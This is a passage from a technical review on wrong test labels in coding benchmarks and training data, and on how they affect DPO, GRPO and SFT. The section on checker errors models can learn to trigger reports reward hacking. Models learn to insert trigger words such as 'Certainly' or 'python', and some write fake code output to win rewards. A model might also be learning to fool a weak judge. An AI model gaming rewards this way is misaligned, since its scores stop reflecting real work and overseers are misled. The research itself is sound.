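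In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench screened by software engineers. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers' pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. After also comparing the patches' behaviour with that of the developers' fixes, they estimated that 11% were wrong.

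Tests that reject correct patches were also common. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) covers 138 tasks from the same subset that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never names, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. Three engineers had approved each of these tasks in the original screening. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after a second audit put the share of broken tasks there at about 30% (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

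### How the SWE-Gym audit worked

Wrong labels distort scores when they occur in a benchmark, but in training data they change what the model learns. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, therefore audited SWE-Gym, a training collection of 2,438 tasks built like SWE-bench. In each task, the model sees the issue and the code but not the tests. SWE-Gym's creators had checked only that the original code fails the tests and that the developers' fix passes them. This check cannot show whether other correct fixes would pass or whether wrong ones would fail.

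Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every assertion in the tests that a fix has to turn from failing to passing. They saw the issue, the developers' fix and the surrounding code, but not how often any model had solved the task. If either model suspected that an assertion could reject a correct fix, each wrote an alternative that followed the issue but differed from the developers' fix on the detail in question, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected an alternative and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. When the models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's fixes and debated the case. They checked 374 tasks this way and cleared 171.

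Zhang and colleagues required each alternative fix to be run because a model that only reads a test can misjudge what the test rejects. Running a fix shows whether the test rejects it, but a model still has to judge whether the fix is a reasonable answer to the issue. The alternative fixes rarely broke anything else, since 98.3% of them passed all the tests of existing behaviour.

To find false positives, the two models labelled patches that had passed the tests, without seeing those tests or the developers' fix. A patch counted as wrong only if both models labelled it incorrect and a script confirmed it. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the developers' fix, but a different output on the patch. This rule catches patches that break something that used to work, but misses patches that fix only part of the problem.

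### How many labels were wrong

Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. About half of these cases involved behaviour that the issue does not require. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

One example comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the issue, removing a nonexistent permission raises no error, although Amazon's real service raises `ResourceNotFoundException`. The hidden test also requires the error message to read "No policy is associated with the given resource." Nobody could infer that wording from the issue. Qwen3.5-9B, the 9-billion-parameter model used in the training experiments, failed all eight attempts at this task. After Zhang and colleagues added the required message to the task description, it passed seven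 of eight.

They repaired 184 tasks in this way. On the repaired tasks that they measured both before and after, the model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task. On unchanged tasks that they measured twice, the average stayed the same.

The errors were most common on tasks the model never solved. Zhang and colleagues drew a training set of 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, after excluding vague issues and tasks with known defects. They compared the 77 tasks that the model failed in all eight attempts with the 435 that it solved at least once. The last row of the table covers the larger pool the set was drawn from and uses separate human labels from a project called PAIChecker.

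| How a flawed task is defined | Never solved, % flawed | Sometimes solved, % flawed |
|---|---|---|
| A test rejects correct fixes, and the task could not be repaired | 74 | 20 |
| The same, confirmed by both models | 68 | 13 |
| Repaired tasks counted as flawed too | 83 | 28 |
| Human labels from PAIChecker | 61 | 21 |

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, reports the same pattern in another collection. When a model never solves a task in SWE-Gym, a faulty test is a more likely explanation than the task's difficulty. Developers often assume that such tasks are too hard and drop them.

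False positives were common at every level of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests of audited tasks, and 484 of them (26.1%) met the strict definition of wrong. The models agreed that only 36.6% were correct, and the remaining 37.3% were undecided. In one case, a patch for the data-analysis library pandas passed every test but ignored the `into` option, which the original code and the developers' fix both handled in the same way. Five of the six different patches that passed this task's tests were wrong.

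### How far people agreed with the verdicts

Two of the researchers checked 105 items by hand without knowing how the models had classified them. They agreed that 33 of 45 suspicious assertions required something that neither the issue nor the code determines. These included all eight from never-solved tasks but only 25 of the 37 (68%) from sometimes-solved ones. If the same share applies to whole tasks, the 20% in the first row of the table falls to about 13%, the same as when both models had to confirm the error. Among 30 assertions that the models had cleared, one researcher objected to three and the other to one.

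The researchers were less sure about the false positives. They judged 10 and 12 of 15 such patches to be wrong, which would reduce the 26.1% to between 17% and 21%. Fifteen patches are too few for a precise correction, and some of the undecided patches must also be wrong.

### Training on audited tasks

To test whether the errors matter, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a task and compares their rewards. They used three sets of 512 tasks with about the same difficulty, and a fourth set that was easier. The first was the original set described above. The second contained only tasks that had survived the audit, 314 of which were also in the first. The third had the same tasks as the second, with extra tests to reduce false positives. The fourth was the original set with the tasks that the model never solved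 replaced by tasks that it sometimes solved.

They trained on each set three times with different random seeds and tested the models on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from a revised version of SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | – |
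| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | 1.4 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 | 0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | 4.5 |

The audited tasks raised scores more than the original tasks did, by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified (about 10 tasks) and 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro (about 17 tasks). The results of the audited and original runs overlap on each benchmark alone. Averaged over both benchmarks, all three audited runs gained more than all three original runs, which would happen by chance one time in 20. This is moderate evidence from one model and one collection.

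Replacing the never-solved tasks did not bring the same benefit. GRPO learns from a task only when some attempts pass and others fail, so a task the model never solves has almost no influence, whether its tests are right or wrong. The harm must come from flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves. In the original set, these supplied 19.5% of the groups of attempts the model learned from. But the audited set also contained more hard tasks on which a reward was possible, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

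Training with the extra tests made no detectable difference to benchmark scores. The tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches from training. Scores changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, well within the variation between seeds. The benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so they could not show whether the model had learned to write fewer of them. But the model had hardly adapted to the new tests even on the tasks it trained on. In the two runs that Zhang and colleagues could compare, it passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a model trained without them.

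In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit from stricter tests. In a pool of 17,861 tasks from three collections, they identified 5,351 whose tests gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the old tests and once with stricter ones. With the stricter tests, the model solved 59.1% of their SWE-bench Verified tasks after 200 training steps. With the old tests, it never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Most of their comparisons rest on one run each. This one used only tasks whose loose tests they had strengthened, which may explain why they saw an effect and Zhang and colleagues did not.

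### What the errors would do to preference pairs

Both teams used reinforcement learning, so any effect on DPO is an inference. But the labels would be the same, because a developer building preference pairs from these tasks would run the same tests. As with shorter programs, a false negative would make a correct fix the rejected response, and a false positive would make a wrong fix the chosen one, usually producing a tied pair in which both fixes are wrong.

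Zhang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how many pairs would be affected. They could remove every suspicious assertion and rerun the tests on 20 of the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, and 30% of the failed attempts then passed. Flawed tasks make up 20% of all the tasks the model sometimes solved. If the 30% share holds for all of these flawed tasks, about 6% of rejected patches would be correct. About 26% of chosen patches would be wrong. With one random pair per task and independent errors, about 70% of pairs would be in the right order. Both patches would be wrong in about 25% of pairs and correct in about 4%. Fewer than 2% would be reversed, as in DSTC's pairs. This estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If half of them are wrong, only about 52% of pairs would be in the right order.

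One task shows how training on a tied pair could mislead a model. The issue calls for a warning in pandas about an outdated kind of input but doesn't give the wording, and the hidden test requires one exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only the test that checks for it. Pairing each pass with each failure would give 12 pairs, and one of those four patches would be the rejected one in eight of them. In those eight pairs, DPO would make the rejected patch less likely because of how it phrases the warning.

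Never-solved tasks are a greater risk for KTO, which can learn from failures alone, than for DPO. They produce no pass/fail pairs, so dropping them would not help DPO. On nine never-solved tasks with faulty tests, a third of the failed attempts passed once Zhang and colleagues removed the suspicious assertions. Since 74% of never-solved tasks have faulty tests, roughly a quarter of the "bad" examples from these tasks might be correct fixes. PLUM avoided this problem by discarding tasks without a passing program, even for KTO.

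These errors might affect DPO more or less than GRPO. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the model cannot keep finding new patches that exploit a weak test, as it can in reinforcement learning. But the model also trains on the same mislabeled pairs in every epoch.

The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, far more than the fraction of a cent that CodeDPO spent on each pair. Reading the assertions without executing anything would be cheaper and might be enough to find faulty tests. Claude's first reading matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's on 95%. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on tasks screened by reading alone.

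## Training on deliberately corrupted labels

An audit can show how many labels are wrong, but it cannot easily show how much harm they do, because flawed tasks also differ from sound ones in other ways. Some researchers therefore start with labels they trust, corrupt a known share of them and train on the result. For preference pairs, a short calculation predicts part of the outcome.

### Random flips in DPO

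Suppose that one program in every pair is truly better, and that each label is reversed with probability $e$, whatever the programs contain. Let $m$ be the DPO margin measured in the true order, so that it is positive when the model favours the better program. A correct label gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(m)$ and a reversed label gives $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The expected loss is

$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

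Since $\sigma(m) = 1 - \sigma(-m)$, the average push on the margin is

$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-m) - e\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - e$$

The push is zero when $\sigma(-m) = e$, which happens at $m = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$.

| Labels reversed | Push at the start, relative to clean labels | Margin at which learning stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 80% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 60% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.85 |
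| 40% | 20% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 |

With 20% of labels reversed and a margin of 1.39, a reversed pair pushes four times as hard as a correct one, but correct pairs are four times as common, so their effects cancel. Random errors in fewer than half the labels therefore weaken the preference without reversing it. This limit on the margin is also quite loose, because with $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.39 means the better program has become about a million times more likely relative to the worse one.

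The formula describes an average over many draws of the labels, but a real dataset contains only one draw per pair. The formula predicts no net learning from purely random labels, yet training on randomly ordered pairs in CodeDPO lowered a small model's HumanEval score by about ten points. A model can memorise arbitrary preferences, which can damage its existing abilities.

The calculation leaves out tied pairs because they have no true order. If their labels were random, they would only pull the margin towards zero. But when tests label two wrong programs, the chosen program is the one whose bug the tests miss, so the same kinds of bug can be preferred repeatedly. In DSTC's data, only about 4% of the pairs with a true order were reversed, so the margin could grow to about 3 if training used only those pairs. The other 61% of DSTC's pairs were tied, and the formula does not cover them.

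It also fails when errors depend on the program. Suppose tests reverse 10% of all pairs. If every pair has a 10% chance of being reversed, the model still learns every preference in the right direction. If the tests instead reverse every pair that involves one bug, then $e = 1$ for those pairs and the push is negative at any margin. The model learns to prefer that bug, even though the overall error rate is still 10%. The wrong test in the `largest(nums)` example causes this kind of error.

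### A loss that corrects for random flips

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\tilde m) - e\,\ell(-\tilde m)}{1-2e}, \qquad \ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$$

where $\tilde m$ is the margin in the labelled order, which may be wrong. At $e = 0.2$, this is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over correct and reversed labels, the subtraction exactly removes the contribution of the reversed ones, leaving the DPO loss on clean labels.

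The correction makes individual updates larger, including those from reversed pairs, by adding $e/(1-2e)$ to the weight of every pair. This addition is 0.33 at a flip rate $e$ of 20% and 2 at 40%. In the theory of Chowdhury and colleagues, matching the guarantee for clean data takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Developers also rarely know $e$, so the paper suggests tuning it by cross-validation.

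An older remedy, conservative DPO, averages the losses for the two possible labels, giving the opposite label a weight of $e$. This subtracts $e$ from each pair's weight and makes the model less confident. If the labels are already noisy, learning stops even sooner, when $\sigma(-m) = 2e(1-e)$. At a flip rate of 40%, it stops at a margin of 0.08 instead of 0.41.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested all three losses by training GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences for 10,000 training pairs, and the researchers reversed each with a probability of 40%. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 with DPO on clean labels. On the corrupted labels, it was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss. However, writing positive film reviews is an easy task,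 and the label errors were exactly the kind that the correction assumes.

Later experiments use more realistic text. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the chosen and rejected answers in up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a chat dataset. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the chance of a swap depend on features of the pair, which is closer to how real labeling errors occur. Neither these experiments nor the one on film reviews was designed to measure preferences about code. The closest controlled evidence for code comes from reinforcement learning.

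### Corrupting test results on MBPP

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems and evaluated it on 90 others. For each training problem, the model wrote 16 programs, which the researchers ran against three tests. The results form a grid with 16 rows and three columns, and a program's reward is the share of tests it passes. Plesner and colleagues flipped passes to failures and failures to passes in four patterns:

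- Single results: each of the 48 results flips independently.
- Whole programs: all three results for a program flip together.
- Whole tests: a test's results flip for all 16 programs.
- Whole groups: either all 48 results flip or none do.

The table shows average rewards on the evaluation problems, measured with uncorrupted tests, after training with 10% of results flipped. GLM4 9B is another open model.

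| What flips together | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, final | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean tests) | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| Single results | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| Whole programs | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| Whole tests | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
| Whole groups | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |

Flipping results program by program lowered the best score by about four points for both models, while flipping whole groups lowered it by one point or less. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but the order makes sense because GRPO compares the programs within a group. At 10% noise, whole-group flips leave 90% of the groups untouched, while program flips leave only $0.9^{16}$, or 19%, untouched. If only one of a group's 16 programs is correct, and each program passes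 either all its tests or none, program flips give full reward to an average of 1.5 wrong programs and 0.9 correct ones.

Flipping the rewards of a whole group reverses every comparison in it, so with a flip rate of $p$, the average advantage (the reward relative to the rest of the group) is $1 - 2p$ times its clean value. The same factor appears at the start of DPO training with reversed labels, because a reversed preference pair is like a flipped group of two. Flipping the rewards of individual programs more closely resembles the effect of faulty tests, since it can also create ties.

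Plesner and colleagues varied the noise rate only for the milder whole-group pattern, with three to six runs per setting. Each score below is the average of two evaluations late in training.

| Groups flipped | Score | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
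| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The loss stayed within about one point up to 20% noise, reached two points at 30% and grew sharply at 40%. The interval at 20% includes a loss of almost three points. The intervals reflect only the variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from the small number of evaluation problems, each worth 1.1 points.

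Part of the model's progress came from a signal that the researchers never corrupted, a penalty of 0.25 for any answer without a properly marked block of code. With half of the groups flipped, test results carried no useful information on average, yet the best score still averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. Learning to format answers correctly probably explains much of that gain, so the experiment may overstate how well the model can learn to program from noisy tests.

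The effect of corrupted labels also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty rewards and report that 46 trained a model, 44 of them using one from the Qwen family. In one mathematics experiment they describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with rewards flipped on 30%.

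### Replacing the tests with a model judge

A model judge's errors are less regular than deliberately introduced ones. In two further runs, Plesner and colleagues had a judge read each program and predict whether it would pass each test. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion, compared with 0.900 when the tests were executed.

With the smaller judge, the score peaked early and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. This would be expected if the model were learning to write incorrect programs that the judge passes, but the researchers did not establish the cause. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller judge's "pass" verdicts were less often correct. The judge that Nechnech and colleagues tested instead erred by rejecting working code. Each judge was used in only one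 run and rated programs from a different model in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of false positives.

### When random errors stop learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of random errors that treats false positives and false negatives separately. It depends on a quantity called Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

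A perfect test has $J = 1$, and a test that accepts correct and wrong programs equally often has $J = 0$. The theory predicts that GRPO learns when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero, and learns the wrong behaviour when it is negative. As long as $J$ is positive, noise slows learning but does not change its eventual result.

To check this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changed the verdict on each program. The model solved about 12.8% of the evaluation problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent.

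| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 60 | 50 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The results match the predicted direction in every row. They do not show that noisy training eventually catches up, because each run stopped after two passes through the data.

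At the same $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The theory can explain this for early training, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group. If a model solves 13% of its attempts, accepting 70% of wrong programs gives a much larger spread than rejecting 70% of correct ones, so the formula gives an initial push about 2.3 times weaker with false positives. Near the end of training, when most programs are correct, the formula gives a stronger push with false positives than with false negatives.

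Real test suites vary widely in $J$. The error rates reported for CodeContests-O give a $J$ of about 0.8. On the more than 4,000 problems where the original CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions, $J$ can be at most 0.1. However, the theory assumes random errors, whereas those tests reject particular programs for particular reasons.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

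In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as its format. A model may therefore learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors. To compare the two kinds, they trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced different faults into an otherwise perfect checker. The table gives the percentage of sums solved at the first attempt after training.

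| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

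The systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to use another format. Systematic false positives did much more harm. A checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from.

The two trigger words led to different results because the models learned different habits along with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, while models rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the model used a trigger before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average.

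The checker's initial error rate predicted poorly how well the models would end up. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse. It also mattered how consistently an error occurred. When "python" fooled the checker only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it and did almost as well as with a perfect checker.

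Test suites for code may often be inconsistent in this helpful way. A careless boundary check might pass the tests for one problem and fail them for the next, so training would not consistently reward the habit. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, weak MBPP tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

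Corrections for random noise may not help with systematic errors. The same survey describes a mathematics experiment in which the wrong reference answers were a model's own mistakes, much as a test written by a model can repeat a bug in its code. A correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. The corrected DPO loss similarly assumes that errors are random, so it would probably not repair pairs reversed by a mistake that programs and tests share.

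### Why a fixed set of pairs may tolerate less noise

In the MBPP experiment, Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up in training. Over 260 steps of 48 problems, each one appeared about 33 times. At a 20% noise rate, flipped groups would almost never outnumber correct ones for any problem. At 40%, they would for roughly one problem in eight. This may help explain why scores held up at 20% and fell at 40%.

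Preference pairs usually keep the same labels throughout training. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), for example, uses a fixed list of pairs to swap in its noise experiments, so a reversed pair is wrong in every epoch. Errors can still cancel across different pairs that train the same preference, but small datasets and many epochs make it easier for the model to memorise the wrong labels. Online training, by contrast, replaces its programs as the model changes, so a mislabelled program no longer affects training once the model stops writing it.

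Much of this advantage disappears when the test itself is wrong, because every new sample is run against the same faulty test. This may be one reason Zhang and colleagues got better results after removing flawed tasks from SWE-Gym.

A fixed set of pairs is probably safer for errors that a model can learn to exploit, because its share of false positives cannot grow during training as it did in the arithmetic experiments.

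## Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning compared

Preference pairs are worth collecting and cleaning only if a model learns something from them that it would not learn from other training. SFT needs only good programs, and reinforcement learning with test rewards needs only problems and tests. Comparisons of the three methods have produced conflicting results, partly because they held different factors fixed.

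### What a fair comparison holds fixed

All methods should start from the same model and use the same problems. SFT and DPO should also use the same good programs, as in PLUM's main experiment, so that any difference comes from the rejected programs.

DPO takes more compute than SFT for the same number of passes through the data, because it also has to process the rejected programs. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, SFT for correctness took an average of 122 minutes across three models of about 7 billion parameters, DPO took 219, and SFT followed by DPO took 344. If SFT followed by DPO scores a point higher than SFT alone, longer SFT might have gained that point too. Reinforcement learning usually takes even more compute, since the model has to keep writing programs throughout training.

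A fair comparison also requires tuning the learning rate for each method and repeating the training runs. Few of the studies below repeat their runs, so the small differences they report between methods are weak evidence.

### Six preferences, three ways of training

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* compares SFT, DPO and the two in sequence on correctness and five other properties. The researchers set aside 500 APPS problems for testing and used 4,500 others for training. They combined human solutions with programs from three models of 32 to 34 billion parameters and kept 120,833 programs that passed all tests.

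For speed, complexity and length, they paired the best and worst of these programs on each problem. They measured speed by counting processor instructions and complexity by counting the independent paths through a program. They used Pylint, a code checker, to find the code smells, and made insecure programs by injecting vulnerabilities into sound ones.

The correctness ranking covered all programs that compiled and used a variant of CodeDPO's mutual ranking. In this variant, a test's score rises when programs fail it, and rises more when those programs are good. This rewards demanding tests, but it would also reward an incorrect test that the best programs fail. The method is therefore safer with existing tests, which were used here, than with tests written by a model.

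The study predicts that SFT is enough when a developer can verify that an answer is the best possible. A program that passes a complete set of tests is correct, and no other program can be more correct. But even when a program is fast, a faster one may be possible. The study therefore predicts that DPO after SFT helps with speed, complexity and length, but not with correctness, security or code smells.

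Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only pair prefers the first answer to the second. The SFT loss reaches zero only when the first answer has a probability of 1. The DPO loss reaches zero once the second answer has a probability of 0, so probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 also bring it to zero, even though the chosen answer has become less likely and an answer that nobody judged has become more likely.

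That is harmful if the third answer is a wrong program and useful if it is a faster one. The researchers call the second case exploration, but the loss does not favour the third answer for being fast. In their measurements, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected programs, even after SFT. They argue that the lost probability moves to whichever answer already had the highest probability under the model, which may or may not be better.

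The researchers trained six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters for up to five epochs. Each score in the table is an average over all six. The security score is the share of secure answers on a separate benchmark. The scores for the other properties are the share of the 500 problems on which at least one of five programs passed all tests and met the preference. The last column shows APO, the study's combined method.

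| Preference | Pairs | Start | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3,868 | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 15.5 |
| Security | 3,145 | 73.0 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| No code smells | 9,077 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Speed | 3,358 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 13.4 |
| Low complexity | 3,392 | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 | 14.5 |
| Short length | 3,349 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 12.6 |

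SFT beat DPO on all six preferences. Adding DPO after SFT worsened results by about five problems on correctness and four on code smells, and made almost no difference to security, as the study predicted.

The prediction for the other three preferences held less well. The sequence did better than SFT on length but worse on complexity. On speed, it did better for four of the six models, but only by one or two problems each, and it did worse by 13 problems for Magicoder.

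DPO did improve the programs that worked. On average, 83.6% of working programs were faster than the APPS solution after SFT alone, compared with 86.2% after SFT followed by DPO. The share that were shorter rose from 92.6% to 96.0%. The researchers suggest that DPO also made the models solve fewer problems, which would explain why the scores in the table barely improved.

The source of the chosen programs may explain SFT's success better than the theory does. People and much larger models wrote them, so SFT gave these small models better programs to imitate. In PLUM, where models imitated their own passing programs, SFT lowered the average score.

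### How APO mixes the two losses

Adaptive Preference Optimization (APO) trains with SFT and DPO at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APO}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}, \qquad \alpha = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the program, and $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives those tokens. This mean is meant to start low, so that the model first learns by imitation, and then rise, so that it later learns mainly through DPO.

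However, $\alpha$ can be high from the start because it averages over tokens. If a model gives every token of a 100-token program a probability of 0.8, the whole program has a probability of about two in ten billion, but $\alpha$ is 0.8 and DPO already has 80% of the weight.

On correctness, APO scored below SFT for four of the six models and tied for two. It had the best averages on security, speed and length. The speed result needs some caution because, with five tries at each of 500 problems, every score must be a multiple of 0.2 points, and three of APO's six speed scores are not. APO took about as long to train as DPO, so it trained much faster than the sequence.

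### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

If SFT works by giving a model better programs to imitate, it should stop working once the model writes equally good ones. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training can still help after that point. A pair can be useful if the chosen answer is better than the rejected one, even if both are worse than what the model already writes.

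In their simplest experiment, which counted bold section headings, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, while DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. DPO had taught the model to add headings, and it wrote far more than any training example contained. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left the initial average almost unchanged.

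Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for simple linear classifiers. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of its angle with the correct direction $\theta^*$. Call the two teachers' directions $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, each of length one, and their cosines $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$. Training a student to prefer the better teacher's labels pushes it roughly along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, and

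$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\ \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0$$

The push therefore points partly in the correct direction, even if both teachers are poor, and errors that the teachers share cancel out. The remaining errors can still do harm if they match the student's own, but unrelated errors rarely line up in a space with many dimensions, so the student improves if training stops in time. Language models' errors may be less independent than this, since different models often misinterpret a problem in the same way.

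To test the idea on a larger scale, the researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already gone through SFT, on pairs of answers. The chosen answer in each pair came from a small model and the rejected one from an even smaller model in the same family. They compared the results with those from training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which was made using much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o ratings.

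| Pairs | Chosen model's own HumanEval+ score | HumanEval after training | HumanEval+ after training | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 86.2 | 79.8 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 76.8 | 84.7 | 81.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 83.7 | 78.1 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 87.4 | 84.4 | 81.7 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 84.7 | 80.8 | 63.0 |

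The cheap pairs matched the expensive ones on average, but neither helped much with code. HumanEval scores fell in all four cases, and HumanEval+ scores rose by at most 1.9 points. Gains were larger in mathematics and chat. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was better at HumanEval+ than the model being trained, so the best pairs were not weak data for code.

Choosing the larger model's answer was a fairly good substitute for using a judge, and matched GPT-4o's preference on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, the trained model's scores rose as the quality gap between the paired answers grew to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two combinations made the model worse. Both preferred answers from a 72-billion-parameter model, one over answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and the other over answers from a 14-billion-parameter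 model. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in these pairs. The researchers suspect that this hurts most when even the rejected answer is better than the model's own.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

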